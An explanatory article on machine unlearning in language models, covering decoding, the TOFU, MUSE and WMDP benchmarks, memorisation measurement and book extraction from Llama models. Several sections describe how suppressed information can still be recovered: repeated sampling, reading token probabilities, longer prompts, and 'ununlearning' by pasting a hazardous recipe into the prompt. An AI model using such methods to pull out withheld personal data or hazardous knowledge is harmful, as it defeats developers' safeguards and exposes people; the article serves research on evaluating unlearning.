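# Why language models keep information their developers want removed, and what repeated querying does to claims of deletion

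## How a language model stores and produces text, and what unlearning is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training one takes an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the web. Some of that writing is material that the developer (whoever trains or runs the model and decides what it should not give out) does not want users to receive. Typical examples are a private person's address, a chapter of a copyrighted novel and a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus. Machine unlearning means trying to remove such material from a model after training. It is hard to tell whether an attempt has worked, partly because a deployed model does not give the same answer every time, so a user who gets nothing on the first try may get the material by asking again.

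### Tokens, weights and training

A model handles text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns the tokens of a prompt into a prediction. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model used in several of the experiments below, has about seven billion weights.

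The weights start random. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the training program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and shifts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. It does this over trillions of tokens. Later training, called fine-tuning, changes the same weights in much the same way, but uses a far smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text, such as example conversations.

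Training on one sentence about where somebody lives changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and each of those weights also carries the effect of countless other sentences. There is therefore no clean way to find a training example in a model, and, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains, a developer cannot delete one like a row from a database.

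### From probabilities to an answer

Given the text so far, the model uses its weights to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, called decoding, builds the answer by repeatedly picking one token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

Suppose the training text included the fact that a private person lives in Truro, and the developer has since trained the model to withhold it. A user asks where she lives. After the words "She lives in", the model gives London a probability of 50%, Leeds 25%, York 20% and Truro 5%.

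Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The user gets London, and gets London again on the thousandth attempt. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, as most deployed systems do, and then Truro comes up about once in twenty answers. (On average, that is: a particular batch of twenty may contain no Truro at all, or three.)

Two common settings change the token probabilities before the decoder samples from them. With temperature, written T, the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A T below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, a T above 1 shifts it towards less probable ones, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. With top-p, the decoder goes down the list from the most probable token, stops as soon as the running total reaches p, and discards the remaining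 tokens.

| Decoding | London | Leeds | York | Truro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 70.4% | 17.6% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 37.7% | 26.6% | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| Sampling, T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 0% |

The weights are identical in every row. Someone who tests the model with greedy decoding will report that it no longer gives out the town, even though the town appears in roughly one answer out of eight at T = 2. A model can start to answer wrongly under greedy decoding while still giving the true answer the same probability as before. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the standard tests of unlearning, calls this an "illusion of forgetting".

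Most answers are several tokens long, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities at each step. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, the whole answer has a probability of 5%.

### Three levels of access

How much of this a user can see or change depends on how they reach the model. In a chat window, the user types and reads text. The operator chooses the decoding settings, can add instructions the user never sees, and can filter the answers.

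A programming interface (API) lets the user's own software send the requests, so repeating a question ten thousand times takes only a few lines of code and some money. Many interfaces also let the caller set the temperature, and some return the probabilities of the leading tokens. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a study of hazardous knowledge in models, assumes an attacker with this level of access, who receives output tokens and logits (the raw scores from which the probabilities are calculated) but cannot see the model's internal activity. A caller who can read the scores doesn't need to sample twenty times to find Truro, because it is in the list with its 5% probability.

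Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model themselves, with no operator applying filters or counting queries. They can choose any decoding settings, compute the probability of any sentence, inspect the internal activations and train the model further.

Access can also differ between users of the same service. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer serve an unlearned model to the general public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. The information would then be removed only from the public copy.

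### Unlearning and its terms

Research on unlearning grew largely out of European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) recounts that lawmakers did not have machine learning in mind when they framed the regulation. Removing a link from a search index is easy, but nobody had a procedure for removing a person's data from a trained network. Researchers later took up unlearning for copyrighted material and dangerous knowledge as well.

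The forget set is the data whose content the developer wants removed. The retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. In the simplest case, it is all the rest of the training data. An unlearning method takes the trained model and the forget set, often with some of the retain set, and returns a model with changed weights. The standard of comparison is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch without the forget set. Ideally, the unlearned and retrained models score alike on every test.

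Liu gives two reasons for not simply retraining the model without the unwanted text. Retraining is expensive, and someone must first find everything to remove, which for Harry Potter would mean tracking down every reference in a trillion tokens. An exact method called SISA makes retraining less expensive. It splits the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one of the N models. But the developer must plan for deletion from the beginning, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge SISA rarely practical for modern language models. Most methods therefore start from the finished model and train it a little more, typically with an objective that lowers the probability of the forget-set text.

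Removal deletes information, or the influence of chosen training data, from a model's weights. Suppression makes the model less likely to output the information, whether or not the weights still encode it.

Researchers use "unlearning" for both removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output, and Bogen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion in policy debates to this double meaning. Neither guarantees the other. A filter on a model's answers suppresses information without changing the model's weights. A developer could also remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data, retrain it, and still get pictures that resemble Spiderman, because such systems combine what they have learned into things that were in no single training example.

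The forget set often only approximates the information someone wants removed. Liu observes that a newspaper can provide its articles but cannot list every quotation and paraphrase of them elsewhere on the web.

### TOFU: invented authors

The three most widely used test sets deal with this problem differently. Maini and colleagues avoided it by making the facts up. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. A trial batch of 50 authors came out too similar, with most born between 1970 and 1980 and book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers", so for the final set they chose details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all 4,000 pairs. This raised its answers' score on ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording and here runs from 0 to 1, from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is to make the model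 forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), and retain the others.

The main measure of forgetting uses probabilities instead of the model's answers. For each question in the forget set, the evaluator divides the average probability of five false answers by the probability of a reworded true one, correcting for length. For example, if an author writes historical fiction, a false answer might say that she writes romance. A model that still favours the truth gets a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model that never trained on the forget set, and a p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference. On the smallest forget set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried exceeded 0.05. Some did on the larger sets, but the resulting models were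 useless for anything else.

TOFU's strength is that the experimenters know where every fact came from. The comparison model also takes little compute to produce, because a base model that was never trained on the fictitious authors needs only fine-tuning on the retain set. However, TOFU covers only facts learned in a short final stage of training, and success there may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining. Maini and colleagues accept this limitation as part of the design. They also concede that a model that produces only gibberish can get a high forgetting score, because it gives both true and false answers a negligible probability, so they report the model's general usefulness alongside that score.

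*K-Bench* (2026), a newer test set, criticizes TOFU more harshly, saying that a model can score well merely by refusing to answer, even if the information is recoverable by other means. That seems too strong, because the ratio depends on how the model ranks true answers against false ones, regardless of what it would output, and one of the four methods that failed on the smallest forget set trains the model to reply with some version of "I do not know the answer". *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that brings the three test sets together, points out more convincingly that TOFU reuses its training questions in the evaluation, so a method may do well on those exact wordings and not on others.

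### MUSE: news and books

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used real text: BBC news articles from after August 2023, with about 0.8 million tokens to forget, and the Harry Potter novels, with about 1.1 million. It started with base models whose pretraining included neither, then fine-tuned them on the texts. Three of its six criteria concern the data's owner. They test whether the model can recite the text, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether an outsider can detect that it was in the training data. The other three concern the developer, and test whether the model stays useful, whether unlearning still works when the forget set is large, and whether it still works when deletion requests arrive one after another.

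Testing recitation separately from knowledge is useful because an unlearning method can reduce one much more than the other. On the news articles, one of the eight methods tested cut the recitation score from 58.4 to 1.2 out of 100, far below the 20.8 of a model that had never trained on those articles. But the model's score on questions about the same articles fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, so a test of recitation alone would have made the method look highly successful.

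MUSE uses real text, so facts in its forget set may also occur in other training documents, a problem that TOFU avoids and that *LUME* (2025) raises as an objection. In the Harry Potter half this is bound to happen, because the retain set consists of articles from a fan wiki about the same books. The comparison model, fine-tuned on the wiki but not on the novels, still scores 28.9 on questions about the novels, against 59.4 for the model trained on both. Some of that 28.9 presumably comes from chance overlap in wording and some from knowledge learned from the wiki, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Zero is therefore the wrong target on MUSE. Four of the eight methods did reach zero on the questions about the novels, but they also did badly on the retain set, where two scored zero and the other two scored 10.7 and 22.8, against 74.5 for the comparison model.

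### WMDP: hazardous knowledge

The third test set, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), tests models without first adding information to them. Li and colleagues had specialists write four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, at a cost of more than $200,000. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. They cover knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, because publishing the most dangerous facts would itself be a hazard. To check that this substitute works, Li and colleagues compared scores on the published questions with scores on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Accuracy was similar on both sets, before and after unlearning.

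An early version of the paper reports that a method called CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. It also reports little loss of general knowledge overall, but a large loss in introductory virology.

WMDP is the only one of the three that deals with knowledge from general training, the source of most of the information that worries developers. It has no retrained model to compare with, because making one would require finding all the hazardous texts and repeating the pretraining without them. Li and colleagues write that a low score suggests the model lacks knowledge needed for misuse. They caution that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since building a weapon takes more than answering questions.

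Even a multiple-choice result depends on the scoring method. The evaluator compares the model's scores for the letters A to D and counts the highest as the model's answer, so a model that assigns 30% to the right letter and 31% to a wrong one gets no credit for the question. As in greedy decoding, only the top-ranked option counts. A model could therefore score 0% even if it ranked the correct option a close second on every question.

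*Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning tests, adds that fixed lists of questions make it easy to design a method that works on those questions and little else. Evaluators also usually run each list only once. MUSE scores one answer per question and WMDP scores one letter, so an answer with a 5% chance, like Truro, would have little or no effect on either score. In TOFU it could affect the measures that use probabilities, but not the ROUGE scores, which Maini and colleagues computed from greedy answers.

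## What it means for a model to hold a piece of information

In the example above, the model named Truro as a private person's town in about one answer out of twenty. It could have done so in several ways. The training data may have contained the sentence "She lives in Truro", which the model can now recite. It may have stated the fact in dozens of wordings, so that the model can also state it in a new one. Or perhaps no training text mentioned both her and Truro, and the model combines a text that places her in Cornwall's only city with another that names the city. Removing one sentence from the training data would stop the model from reciting it, but the model might still give the town in the other ways.

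### Memorised, known and derivable information

Bogen and colleagues separate observed information, which the developer explicitly presents to the model during training, from latent information, which appears nowhere in the training data but which someone can get from the model because of the patterns it has learned. If the training data include "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", then the whole sentence is observed information, and so is the number on its own. Their example of latent information starts from two training sentences, one about Carlos going to Susan's house for a birthday party on Thursday and one giving Philadelphia as Susan's home. It follows that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no sentence puts him there. (He might join the party by video call, in which case the inference is wrong. Latent information doesn't have to be true.)

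Memorised text is observed information whose exact wording has affected the weights, so that the model gives it a higher probability than its predictability would explain. A fact that the model knows in many wordings is harder to classify. It is observed, because the developer presented it, perhaps thousands of times. But when the model answers a question phrased unlike anything in its training data, it also relies on general patterns of language. This kind of knowledge can survive after the model can no longer recite the text, as it largely did in the MUSE test on news articles.

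The difference matters when a developer puts together a forget set. A memorised passage appears at least once in the training data, where a text search can find it. A widely known fact may appear in many different wordings, and a search will miss some of them. A derivable fact might not appear in the data at all.

Models can also derive methods. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive formulas for toxic molecules. A developer could leave out every document about such molecules and still produce a model that can work out the formulas. Leaving out the chemistry as well would remove far more than the developer wanted. Bogen and colleagues call the most complex combinations of observed and latent information "higher-order concepts", with examples ranging from Marie Curie to mathematical reasoning, and concede that the boundary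 with ordinary latent information is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why producing a text does not prove memorisation

A language model predicts text, so it will sometimes produce the exact words of a document it was not trained on. A model retrained without a particular phone number can still produce that number, because it has learned from others what phone numbers look like. When a model's output matches something in its training data, the model may likewise have produced it from general patterns.

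The length of a reproduced passage helps to distinguish memorisation from predictability. Token probabilities multiply, so the probability of producing an exact passage falls quickly with its length. If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token passage about 0.003%. Reproducing a long passage word for word one time in three therefore suggests memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that Llama 1 30B, an early Meta model, has a 35.2% probability of completing a long quotation from *The Great Gatsby* exactly when given its first part.

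That study used 50-token continuations and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. By this measure, most of the 14 models tested had not memorised most of the 200 books. Llama 3.1 70B, a later and larger Meta model, was an exception. It had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from the opening few words, without random sampling.

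The 0.1% threshold is cautious, but it is still a judgement call. Whether a given probability is evidence of memorisation depends on how probable the passage would have been if it had not been in the model's training data.

### The matched comparison

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a measurement to distinguish memorised text from text that is merely predictable. A model can't have memorised text it never saw, so any probability it gives such text must come from the text's predictability. The paper therefore scores training texts alongside comparable unseen ones, uses the unseen scores to set a threshold, and claims memorisation only for training texts that score above it.

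Their main experiment used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, so they could check what it was trained on. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries in the training data, dated from January 2021 to December 2023, and another 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. They split each passage into a 50-token opening and a continuation of either 10 or 50 tokens. Using the same settings for both groups, they gave the model each opening and computed the probability of the exact continuation, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling.

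They then chose a false-positive rate, the share of unseen passages they would accept mislabelling as memorised. For a rate of 0.1% with 5,000 unseen passages, the threshold is the fifth-highest unseen score, and a training passage has to score strictly above it to count as memorised. If a new passage were also unseen and had been picked in the same way as the other 5,000, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. Rates below 1 in 5,001 would need more unseen passages.

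| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token continuations | 50-token continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced under greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate from the unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 95% | 0.00089% |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With greedy decoding, the model either reproduces a continuation or doesn't, so there is no threshold to adjust, and the test gives one rate for training passages and another, the false-positive rate, for unseen passages. At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the rate for training passages. Someone who tested only training text and attributed every match to memorisation would be wrong about roughly a quarter of the matches, though the comparison can't identify which ones. At 50 tokens, the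 model reproduced only one continuation from the unseen group, and that was older text it had probably seen in training.

The lower half of the table uses the exact probabilities instead. A 10-token continuation counts as memorised only if it is nearly certain, while a 50-token one needs a probability of only about one in 110,000. The model produces short continuations far more often, but long ones provide more evidence of memorisation.

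This is awkward for personal data, because a town, a diagnosis or a birthday is usually only a few tokens long. At three tokens, the false-positive rate under greedy decoding was about 22%. Cooper and colleagues tested passages rather than facts about people, but the same logic should apply to Truro. The 5% means little until someone compares it with the probability the model gives Truro for similar people who don't appear in its training data. If that probability is also about 5%, perhaps because the question includes a Cornish employer, the model is inferring the town from context. If it is one in 10,000, the model has very probably learned something about her.

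Unseen texts that closely match the training texts are hard to find. A Wikipedia entry from 2024 can reuse older text, and Cooper and colleagues found that twelve of their 5,000 supposedly unseen passages did. Most of the twelve had high scores, which pushed the threshold up. At the strictest false-positive rate, removing them raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token continuations from 0.44% to 3.06%. Reused text therefore makes the test too cautious. If the unseen texts are harder to predict than the training texts, the threshold will be too low and the test won't be cautious enough. Some texts, such as Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, have no close match because their author is dead.

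Ken Liu and colleagues, and separately John Morris and colleagues, argued in 2025 that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can complete texts word for word even when those texts were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the material they treated as unseen, so some of the counterexamples may be memorisation. Both sides accept that a match alone doesn't prove memorisation. The matched comparison offers a way to judge when a match does count as evidence, provided that the unseen texts really are unseen.

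A score above the threshold is evidence that the model holds a passage, but a score below it isn't evidence that the passage is absent. The passage may still be in the weights, and a different opening or different settings might bring it out. The test can therefore help an author show that a model memorised her novel, but it can't support a developer's claim to have deleted it.

### Memorised text that nobody could sample

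Cooper and colleagues used a simpler version of the comparison for whole books, which does not guarantee a false-positive rate. They took four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They scored overlapping 50-token continuations throughout both books and used the highest score in the unseen book as the threshold. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The second novel repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen, so they removed such quotations before setting the threshold.

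The thresholds came out between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even with thresholds this low, not all text counts as memorised. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 38% per token, whereas picking 50 tokens at random from a list of 100,000 would produce a given passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. In Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one continuation scored above the threshold. In *The Da Vinci Code*, by contrast, passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of the text. The share was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

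The evidence is weakest for passages just above the threshold, since each threshold is the maximum from one comparison book and another book might have set it higher. But most of the result holds even if the required probability is 100,000 times higher, with the three figures still at 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

A user would never see most of this text by sampling. To have a 95% chance of getting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ once, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues think it misleading to call such text extractable, so they count text as "extractable memorisation" only if it is memorised, meaning that its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure can produce it with near certainty within a stated number of queries. When they set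 the limit at 100,000 queries and near certainty at 95%, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ. More than half of the novel is therefore in the weights but out of reach of a user who samples 100,000 times.

Whether a passage is "out of reach" depends on the procedure, however. Cooper and colleagues mention another decoding method that can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 samples, and a different opening might raise a passage's probability. The figures also apply only to someone trying to get the text out of the model. Anyone who already has the text and can run the model can find its probability in a single pass.

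The two-part definition fits the distinction between suppression and removal. A developer who lowers a passage's probability from 50% to 10⁻¹⁵ has suppressed it very effectively, because it is now practically impossible to sample. But 10⁻¹⁵ is still a million times the highest book threshold, so the passage would still count as memorised by the matched comparison.

### Hard cases

If a user pastes in a paragraph from the training data and the model repeats it word for word on request, a naive test would record an extraction. Cooper and colleagues tried this with the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, using the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and of 3,000 later entries it had not seen. The model copied 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen passages exactly. These rates are practically the same, so the comparison provides no evidence of memorisation.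 Carlini and colleagues noticed the problem in 2021 and disallowed such prompts, but a comparison with unseen text makes that rule unnecessary.

A famous quotation is less clear-cut. Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" must be on a huge number of web pages, so large models have very likely memorised it. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version of this test to Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky line. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. The Brunson prompt reused several words of the remark, which presumably helped,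 and a single unseen quotation is far too little to estimate a false-positive rate. Still, the result shows that a model can pass the test without having memorised the text, so passing it isn't a good reason to think Llama 2 has memorised the Gretzky line, though it probably has.

It is also harder to distinguish memorising a famous quotation from knowing it, because the same words appear in so many different training documents.

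No sentence states where Carlos will be on Thursday, but the model can infer it from two facts: he is going to the birthday party, and Susan lives in Philadelphia. If he asks the developer to make the model forget where he will be, the developer has to remove one of those facts, and someone may have good reason to keep both. A model retrained without any statement of his whereabouts would count as perfectly unlearned, but could still answer "Philadelphia".

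The choice of sentences for the matched comparison also needs care here. The model may give "Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday" a much higher probability than sentences that put strangers in random cities. Someone who used those sentences to set the threshold might conclude that the model had memorised a sentence that was never in its training data. A fairer comparison would use other unstated facts that follow just as directly from the training data, and the sentence about Carlos would probably not stand out among them.

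When a fact is in the prompt, it matters how much of the answer the user has supplied. If a user types that Susan lives in Philadelphia and then asks where she lives, the model only has to copy the answer. Bogen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a developer has retrained a model without one person's records. A user enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers a health condition from what it learned from similar people's records. The person's condition was in neither the prompt nor the training data. Enlarging the forget set to cover everything about this person would not help, because the inference rests on other people's records, and those people may have been happy for the developer to use them.

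Dangerous knowledge can come back in the same way. A user might find a recipe for a toxic molecule elsewhere, paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain the difficult steps. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning". A low score on WMDP would not rule this out, because its multiple-choice questions don't test what a model can do with a recipe the user provides.

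## Why models are trained on information that developers later want removed

Developers train models on as much writing as they can collect, and rarely intend to teach them somebody's address or the text of a novel. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents. That is far too many for anyone to read before training, so some unwanted text gets in unnoticed. Developers include other text because it makes the model more useful, and later find out that someone objects to it or that it is dangerous.

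### Memorised books

One source of training text is Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated as a torrent. Meta trained its Llama models on it, and authors have since sued. But a model does not necessarily memorise a book it was trained on. Larger models generally reproduce more of their training text, text repeated more often in the training data is easier to extract, and longer prompts bring out more of it. Carlini and colleagues examined these three factors in 2023, according to *Reason to Rote* (2025).

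Cooper and colleagues studied 200 books and found that memorisation can vary widely between them. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*. Because the average doesn't show such differences, the researchers also measured each book separately. Their measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one 50-token passage that the model would reproduce with a given probability when prompted with the 50 tokens before it. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

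| Book and model | Coverage at a probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

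The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, which contains both novels. Model size explains only part of the difference. Pythia, by far the smallest, memorised almost nothing of *Harry Potter*, but the two Llama models are almost the same size, and at the 50% level the newer one covers about ten times as much of the book. Llama 3.1 70B also covers about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the developer's training choices matter greatly. For *Sandman Slim*, the usual order reverses at the 50% level, where Pythia has the highest coverage, although all the figures are tiny.

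The clearest sign of what repetition does comes from Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced text from only four small areas of the book. These included verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, both of which Coates and many web pages quote. The seven largest models in the study all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations. Even if a developer kept the novel out of the training data, the model could probably still recite those lines.

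Prompt length affects how much memorised text a test finds. At the study's usual 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, so the shorter test would have missed most of what the model had memorised.

Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates before training, but a search for identical documents would miss passages that only partly overlap. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes research suggesting that models can assemble a memory from such passages. The survey also repeats a warning from 2022 that memorisation will probably get worse as models grow unless developers act against it. The Llama results are consistent with this warning, although newer versions usually memorised more even at the same size.

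### Why a model might need to memorise rare examples

Repetition explains why a model memorises a famous speech, but not why it would memorise something that occurs only once in its training data. An argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) implies that a program sometimes has to memorise such one-off examples to be accurate.

Feldman's argument concerns classification, in which a program learns to give each example a label, such as "bird" for a photograph of a bird. He measures how far the program has memorised a label by comparing training runs with and without that example. Suppose it labels an odd photograph of a kingfisher correctly 90% of the time after training on it, but only 20% of the time after training on everything else. The memorisation score is then 0.7. The argument runs as follows:

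1. Real data contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds show many species, in close-up, in foliage and in the sky, and some of these combinations hardly ever occur.
2. The program does not know beforehand how common each kind is, and it may be unable to label a kind accurately until it has seen at least one example.
3. In a training set of *m* examples, some kinds will appear exactly once.
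4. Some of these have a frequency of around 1 in *m*, so they are likely to matter when people use the program. Others are so rare that they will practically never come up again. From a single example, the program can't tell which is which.
5. In long-tailed data, the kinds with a frequency of around 1 in *m* make up a substantial share of all cases.

The program must therefore memorise the labels of one-off examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, including many that will never be useful. These can include wrong labels, because if the program has only one example to go on and labels are usually right, it does better to use the label it has.

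Feldman also works out what it costs not to memorise. In the simplest version of his model,

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the program gets wrong),

where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ᵐ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ᵐ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among *m* examples with probability *m*α(1 − α)ᵐ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared once. Each one-off example that the program gets wrong adds, on average, τ to the share of future cases it gets wrong.

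His numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Here τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are one-offs. If there are ten equally common labels, a program that guesses the labels of these one-offs will get about 7,650 wrong. Multiplying 7,650 by τ gives an extra error of about 7 percentage points, on top of a best possible error of about 15%.

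That result concerns an abstract model, so Feldman and Zhang tested it on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Training one network without each photograph in turn would have taken far too long. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared the networks trained on a given photograph with those that weren't. About 32% of the photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these from the training data lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

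That difference is modest, since a random third of the collection was nearly as useful as the memorised third. Individual pairs of photographs are better evidence for the theory. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training photograph raised the chance that a test photograph would be labelled correctly by at least about 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended this much on just one training photograph.

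Some evidence from text also supports the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that, on language tasks, removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, proposing that a model can form new combinations of rare features it has memorised separately.

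Critics question how widely the argument applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether the theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets, and adds that memorising many wrong labels can reduce accuracy. *SoK* (2023), another survey, notes that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example, though Feldman's theory also predicts this. For language models, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites several studies that link memorisation to worse performance on new problems, especially in logic, mathematics and coding, but also recent work that found no such harm in factual reasoning.

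Memorising a label also differs from memorising a text. Learning that an odd photograph shows a kingfisher helps a model label other odd photographs of kingfishers, whereas learning Susan's phone number only helps it answer questions about that number. Feldman's theory still explains why a model would memorise the number, because the training procedure can't separate it from information with wider uses. But a developer can know that phone numbers have no wider use and delete them before training. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some memorisation in an accurate model, but much less reason to keep a particular person's data.

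### Knowledge with legitimate uses

Hazardous knowledge is harder to give up than a phone number because many people have good reasons to want it. O'Brien and colleagues reproduce example questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. One is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone developing a gene therapy would want to know this, but the question is in the test because someone modifying a virus might too.

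Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests molecules for new drugs. It is meant partly to let people with less expertise do this work, but its output alone can't establish whether a molecule is safe for people to take. That requires laboratory experiments and drug trials. They also imagine a user who has almost everything needed to make a toxic molecule and asks about a single chemical reaction. The same answer might be harmless if given to anyone else, so the developer would have to know what the user already knows and intends to do before deciding whether to provide it.

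The hope for a model that can do "everything but X" has been compared to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A device as limited as a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it also has few other uses. I don't think the comparison shows whether a developer can remove a narrow piece of knowledge without losing too many of the model's other abilities, but it does explain why removing a broad subject would make a model much less useful.

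Some developers therefore keep the knowledge and restrict its use. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its cyber functions, since defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws in systems. When the same weights serve both restricted and trusted users, the developer can't remove the knowledge for one group without removing it for the other.

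### Requests that come after training

Even a careful developer can't know to leave out information that nobody has objected to yet. Liu divides the reasons for unlearning into access revocation, where someone withdraws permission to use data or never gave it, and model correction, where the developer wants to fix something undesirable the model has learned. In both cases, the reason for removal may appear only after the model is trained.

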